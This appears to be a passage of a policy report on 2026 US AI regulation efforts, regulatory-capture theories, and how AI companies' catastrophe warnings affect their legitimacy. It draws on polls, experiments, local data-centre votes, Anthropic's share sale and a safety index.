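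The draft order to create an AI regulator under the SEC had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House seems to have dropped that plan without entirely giving up on self-regulation. It set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the September accord. The task force's chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may permit companies to create a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

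### The Senate draft

Congress came closest to a law on catastrophic risk in September. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, negotiated with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill mainly about biological and nuclear threats. Writing on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected the bill as early as the following week.

The senators never published a text, so its contents come from aides and lobbyists. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises them:

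- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes.
- The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

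The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Both companies supported federal regulation in general but disagreed about this version.

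In a letter of 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies. The groups also asked them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The draft's override of state law was therefore a problem for people who otherwise wanted it to pass.

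Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* that Trump saw no role for Congress on AI, although Thune said of limits on frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me". By the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz blamed the lack of agreement between the parties and said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

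### The position in December

The United States still has no federal law on catastrophic AI risk, but the bills have become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the labs. CAISI could limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight.
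- Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make labs get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the tests.
- Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

SAFE is the first of these bills to deal directly with pacing. It came out within days of Amodei's second pacing essay, so work on it must have started earlier, and it isn't simply his plan in legal form. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is delay. The commerce secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

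The accord's six signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for safety controls by the end of January. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the promises remain voluntary and there is no deadline for completing the audits. A lab could therefore keep its promises even if its audit took two years and found serious problems.

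### Testing regulatory capture

People in this debate use "regulatory capture" to mean two different things. Sacks and Marc Andreessen say that large labs ask for strict rules and get what they want, while smaller companies bear most of the cost. Many of the industry's critics believe nearly the opposite, that companies resist rules and weaken the ones they can't stop, which exposes the public to more risk. These views are called the barrier theory and the dilution theory here.

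| Case | Position of the largest companies | Who would bear most of the direct cost | Which theory fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Mostly accepted it | Largest labs | Neither |
| SB 1047 | Most opposed it | Largest labs | Dilution |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Anthropic backed SB 53; it and OpenAI welcomed the final RAISE Act | Largest labs | Dilution |
| Ban on state rules | Several wanted it; Anthropic opposed it | States, which would lose powers | Neither, since the industry lost |
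| EU duties | Divided | Large model developers | Neither, mostly |
| 2 June order | Anthropic and OpenAI backed the longer review; Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly did not | Largest labs | Dilution |
| 12 June directive | Anthropic objected | Anthropic and its customers | Neither |
| Self-regulatory body | Several leaders praised the idea | Large labs, through fees | Barrier in part, but it stalled |
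| Senate draft | OpenAI supportive, Anthropic sceptical | Largest labs | Barrier in part, but it stalled |

The barrier theory holds that strict rules help big companies. It is partly right about who asks for rules, but it has to explain why so many big companies oppose them. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all asked for rules, while Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants no new AI laws.

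The theory's prediction about costs is less accurate. Most of these measures apply only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue, so they exempt the startups Sacks worries about. The EU's threshold, which matches the one Sacks objected to in the draft bill, is a partial exception. The self-regulatory body came closest to what the theory predicts, since the leading labs would have paid for it and helped write the standards that later competitors had to meet.

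The supposed beneficiaries of regulation have not often gotten what they wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a 90-day review but got a 30-day one. Anthropic also asked for a fair process for blocking models, but the government blocked Anthropic's models without one.

The barrier theory is mainly about licensing, and the United States has no AI licensing law, so this record can't refute it. The MONITOR Act would provide a better test. If Congress passed it, researchers could count the new developers that applied for approval over the next five years and measure how long each waited and what share of its revenue the process cost. A sharp fall in the number of new developers would support Sacks, though rising training costs could also cause one.

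The dilution theory fits more of the cases. SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the June order all lost strict provisions after companies or their allies objected. The June order is the best example because the objections, the postponement and the shorter review came within two weeks. Voters apparently disagreed with the companies. In a Future of Life Institute poll released that May, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The institute campaigns for such tests, but 79% is high enough that a majority would remain even if the questions were considerably biased.

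Bills can be weakened for reasons other than industry influence. Wiener may have dropped the audits from SB 53 because few competent auditors existed, and some of the changes to SB 1047 answered reasonable complaints about punishing companies before they had hurt anyone. The record also leaves out rules that nobody proposed because the industry would have blocked them. Those rules would support the theory that industry pressure dilutes regulation, if they could be identified.

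### Other explanations

Trump himself gave competition with China as his reason in May, and it has clearly made him less willing to burden American labs. But it doesn't predict his actions very well. In July, a strong new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot made officials work faster on a regulator, to give American companies more certainty. The June directive hurt a leading American lab, even though the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite objections from Nvidia and other companies. Competition with China can justify looser rules, stricter rules, or a ban on Chinese models, so something else must determine which the administration chooses.

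The president's preferences explain a good deal more at the federal level. Trump repealed Biden's order, postponed his own, and gave Congress little encouragement. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the September accord as proof that working with AI companies was better than regulating them. But Trump's preferences change, and they depend on who talks to him last. TechCentral.ie describes rival camps among his officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Under Secretary Emil Michael worried that Mythos would be abused or reach China, while Wiles and Bessent wanted voluntary early access. A president who listens to each camp in turn could easily sign a voluntary order and then permit a compulsory ban ten days later. His preferences don't explain regulation in California or Europe, where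 he couldn't veto anything.

Disagreement among companies explains much of the rest. When the leading labs accepted a mild rule, as with the final RAISE Act and the June order, it usually passed. When they split over a stronger one, as with SB 1047 and the Senate draft, supporters and opponents could each quote a lab that agreed with them, and the measure failed. But the EU acted despite Meta's objections, and the self-regulatory body stalled despite unusual agreement among rivals. The pattern is also based on few cases, and in several of them the president or a governor had other reasons to say no.

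The power to block a model will probably provide the best test of these explanations. All three December bills include it, and Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January. If the companies unite behind a bill and Trump vetoes it, the president's preferences matter most. If the blocking power is gone from the bill after the labs have lobbied on it, that will be the strongest evidence yet for the dilution theory.

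## How warnings of catastrophe affect the legitimacy of AI companies

Even if no law stops an AI company, it still needs other people's acceptance. Customers have to use its products, investors have to finance them, and towns have to let it build data centres. The management scholar Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of the society around it. He described three kinds:

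- Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest. A teacher accepts an AI company because its chatbot saves her time, or because she thinks it listens to customers like her.
- Moral legitimacy comes from a belief that the company is doing the right thing. People may judge this by its results, by its procedures (such as how it tests its models) or by the character of its leaders.
- Cognitive legitimacy comes from habit. Few people ask whether electricity companies should exist, even if they hate their own supplier.

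A company can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments. She complained that the government's plan is to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". AI companies have pragmatic legitimacy with her but little moral legitimacy.

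Warnings of catastrophe probably damage cognitive legitimacy more than other kinds of legitimacy. A chief executive who says his product could end civilisation invites people to ask whether his company should exist.

### What a company could gain or lose by warning

When an AI company warns of catastrophe, people might conclude that the company is honest and that somebody careful has to handle such a dangerous technology. Dario Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on people drawing this conclusion. They might instead see the warning as advertising, since an AI system that could take over the internet would presumably also be useful to businesses. Or they might take the warning literally and decide that nobody should build the product, as Bernie Sanders did. The same person can have more than one of these reactions.

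Asking for regulation can also make a company look better or worse. Suchman noted that organisations trying to repair their legitimacy sometimes invite regulation or appoint watchdogs, as a kind of bond against future misconduct. But Blake Ashforth and Barrie Gibbs, in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* (1990), warned that an organisation already under suspicion can deepen that suspicion by trying too visibly to look respectable.

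In September 2026, experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the AI labs appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety rules. According to the AP analysis, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the companies treated the resignation of Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders. They were preparing to sell shares at the time, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which analyses private investment, thought looking like the safest bet would help the largest labs attract money and keep smaller competitors out. "They're creating a wall or a moat", he said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026).

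Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, criticised talk of existential risk for pushing aside present dangers, and said that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. The analysis adds hacking incidents, surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres to the subjects that the labs would rather avoid. The hacking incidents don't belong on that list, because Amodei built his September essay around one. Anthropic also fought the Pentagon in public over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Shoker's point fits the environmental effects of data centres better, since the labs barely mention them in their warnings.

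An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is accurate, but a company can hold a position for years and still benefit from it. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Her remark partly supports the critics' complaint that labs want to supervise themselves, but OpenAI had also told reporters that labs need independent auditors if the government won't regulate them.

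The critics identified a plausible motive, which doesn't tell us whether the warnings actually won anyone over.

### Public opinion in 2026

Most Americans were already uneasy about the speed of AI before the September warnings, so the warnings don't seem to have created that unease. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, a poll from early 2026, six in ten registered voters said that the use of AI was moving too fast. In a YouGov poll that spring, 71% said the same, according to TechRadar. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in the last week of September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

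These pollsters asked different groups slightly different questions, so the apparent fall from 71% to 64% is not evidence that people became less worried. The polls also show no sharp rise in worry.

Other measures did get worse during the year. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. In a YouGov poll taken the weekend after Amodei's September essay, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

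Most of these questions are about the technology rather than the companies. The closest measure of the companies' moral legitimacy in America is a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Nearly three in four respondents said that technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half thought that slowing AI development would be good. The labs' leaders say much the same about the pace of development, but agreeing with them on this evidently doesn't make people satisfied with their companies.

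*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain said they were not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Both industries have survived for decades with very little moral legitimacy because their customers keep coming back. AI companies may be in a similar but milder position. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it worsened.

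### Who the public wants in charge

If the labs hoped their warnings would earn them control of their own oversight, they started with little public support for it. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and a required government review of the most capable models to a voluntary one by 65% to 22%.

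The institute made voters choose between pairs of policies, and the results depended heavily on the pairing:

| Choice offered | Preferred | Rejected | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |

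The ban would last until research proved such systems safe. About a fifth of voters preferred it to strict standards, but nearly two thirds preferred it to leaving the companies alone. Most voters therefore seem willing to let AI companies continue if someone else can make them act responsibly.

The question's wording may have exaggerated support for regulation. The standards explicitly covered bioweapons and loss of human control, while the option without regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people would find attractive. The often quoted figure that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" comes from asking people whether they agreed with a statement, which survey respondents tend to do. The institute also found majority support for oversight across eight versions of the question, ranging from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. Claims Journal's *AI Safety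 Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a similar result from the autumn, when a vast majority favoured making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks.

People apparently want the government to supervise the AI labs, but they don't trust politicians much either. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only 31% approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they trusted neither.

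The polls also differ on age. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Young people's opinions may have changed over the summer, but the institute also recruited from online panels that anyone can join, while AP-NORC drew a random sample. Neither poll alone is a sound basis for conclusions about how young people react to the warnings.

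### Warnings and incidents arrived together

By the last week of September, an American who followed the news could have heard about the attack on Hugging Face, a breach of an Australian government website, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, Trump's reply and two chief executives' appearance at the Security Council. A poll taken that week measures their combined effect. The warnings also cited the incidents as evidence, so even someone trying to explain her own change of mind might not know whether the warnings or the incidents had caused it.

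Older worries complicate this further. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned "Terminator", the 1984 film about murderous machines. Any of these polls could count him as worried even if he had never heard of Amodei.

The timing of polls could help a little in separating the effect of the warnings from that of the security incidents. A pollster that asked the same question in June, August and late September would have readings from before the Hugging Face attack, after it, and after the September warnings. A rise between June and August couldn't be due to the September warnings. A rise after August would be harder to interpret, because the Australian breach became public in the same month as Amodei's essay.

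### Experiments on stories about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested Shoker's claim that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

Except for a comparison group that read nothing, each participant read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. Some people read only about existential risks, some only about present harms and some only about benefits. In the first experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they judged how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they judged all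 three.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the warnings distracted them. But this difference fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it disappeared when they repeated the question with more people.

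The experiments are good evidence that an individual can worry about more than one kind of harm. But a Senate committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them among the harms it considers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts the result for individuals but says it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Shoker's criticism is mostly about institutions, so the experiments don't refute it.

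Other critics say that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. This is probably right about the first wave of investment in 2023, but it explains less about 2026, when the companies' own leaders were warning of extinction while raising money.

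Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but not trust in AI companies. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether a company's own warning of catastrophe changes trust in that company. Psychologists have studied something similar, which they call "stealing thunder". Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people considered a company more credible if it revealed its own crisis than if somebody else did. This suggests that labs gain credibility by publishing incidents themselves, and that OpenAI lost some in Australia by letting three months pass. The finding applies less to warnings of extinction, because a company that admits a past mistake can apologise and fix it, while a lab that predicts a disaster is usually still building the thing it says could cause one.

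A researcher could test this with four versions of a news story about an invented AI company. One version would be neutral, one would report that the company's agents had broken into a website, one would quote its chief executive's warning of catastrophe, and one would include both. Readers would say whether they trusted the company, whether they would use its product and whether the government should let it operate, which correspond roughly to moral, pragmatic and cognitive legitimacy. With 1,000 readers per version, the researcher could probably detect a change of about six percentage points.

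### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026 Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by a CNBC count that Political Wire reported. Most of the measures would restrict construction, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

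These votes came a few weeks after AI's makers called it dangerous, but they may not reflect what residents think of AI. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A resident who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still object to a noisy building that uses as much power as a small city. Residents have fought warehouses and wind farms for similar reasons.

The AI Policy Institute's June survey suggests that opposition to local data centres is partly about AI itself. When voters had to choose between banning the centres and allowing them with no rules on AI, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules, with protection against extreme risks and help for displaced workers. Those conditions reduced support for a ban by a third, even though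 they would not lower electricity bills or save water.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of fears about AI, because the package also included help for workers and some people may have assumed that "safety requirements" covered the building as well as the software. Also, no town offered its residents a choice like this in November. Still, a lab that wants permission to build might gain more from accepting binding rules on its models than from more advertising about local jobs.

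### Anthropic's share sale

Investors reacted very differently from local voters. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% that day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The prospectus available to buyers mentioned existential risk. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. In between, Amodei asked Congress to slow his industry down and delayed Anthropic's next model.

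Warnings of catastrophe didn't stop Anthropic from raising a record amount of money. Investors may still have thought the danger was serious, because a share price is almost useless for measuring the risk of extinction. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If it did, her Anthropic shares would be worthless, but so would her savings, her house and her government bonds. The risk therefore gives her no financial reason to prefer the bonds, and she can value the shares as if everyone will survive. She may even pay more for them if she takes the warning as a sign that the product is very powerful.

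Smaller disasters should matter to her, because they could ruin Anthropic without damaging her other property. If there were a 2% chance each year that an incident would bankrupt a company worth $1.75 trillion, the expected loss to its shareholders would be $35 billion a year. Buyers must have thought this risk was low, or that the likely profits outweighed it. Some may have believed, as Rolfes suggested, that a reputation for caution makes a lab a safer investment.

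The price also reflects only the views of people who wanted to buy. At the first day's closing price, the 980 million shares were roughly 5% of the company, so Anthropic needed only enough investors to buy that fraction. People who think Anthropic should not exist don't buy shares, whereas in a referendum their votes would count as much as anyone else's. The sale is strong evidence that Anthropic has pragmatic legitimacy with people who have money to invest, but it is almost no evidence of moral legitimacy.

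### How independent assessors grade the companies

In July the Future of Life Institute published grades for nine AI companies, in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of seven researchers and governance experts judged them on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Here are the grades of the six Western companies, next to what their leaders say in public about catastrophe:

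| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | What its leaders say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Warn of catastrophe |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Warn of catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Warn of catastrophe |
| Meta | D+ | F | Mostly reassuring |
| xAI | F | F | Elon Musk has warned for about a decade |
| Mistral | F | F | Play the danger down |

The three labs whose leaders warn most consistently ranked highest. But the panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, even though Musk has also warned of catastrophe. No company did well by absolute standards, and the panel called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

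The grades may favour companies that share the institute's views. Two of the indicators are whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. David Krueger, one of the seven judges, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But only a few of the 37 indicators are of this kind, and Anthropic led in five of the six areas the panel graded. The evidence stops at 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face attack or the delays the labs announced in the autumn.

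According to the index, "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The panel was objecting to reassuring messages that didn't match the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, not to their warnings. The panel's complaint about promises is more damaging to the labs that warn of catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all posted what Suchman calls a bond by pledging to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. All four had since weakened or dropped that pledge, and some of them said that pausing now depended on what competitors did.

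A company that warns of disaster and asks for trust needs somebody else to confirm that it is being careful. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they choose. The auditors that the labs have promised to hire by the end of December will have the same problem, because the companies they judge will pay them.
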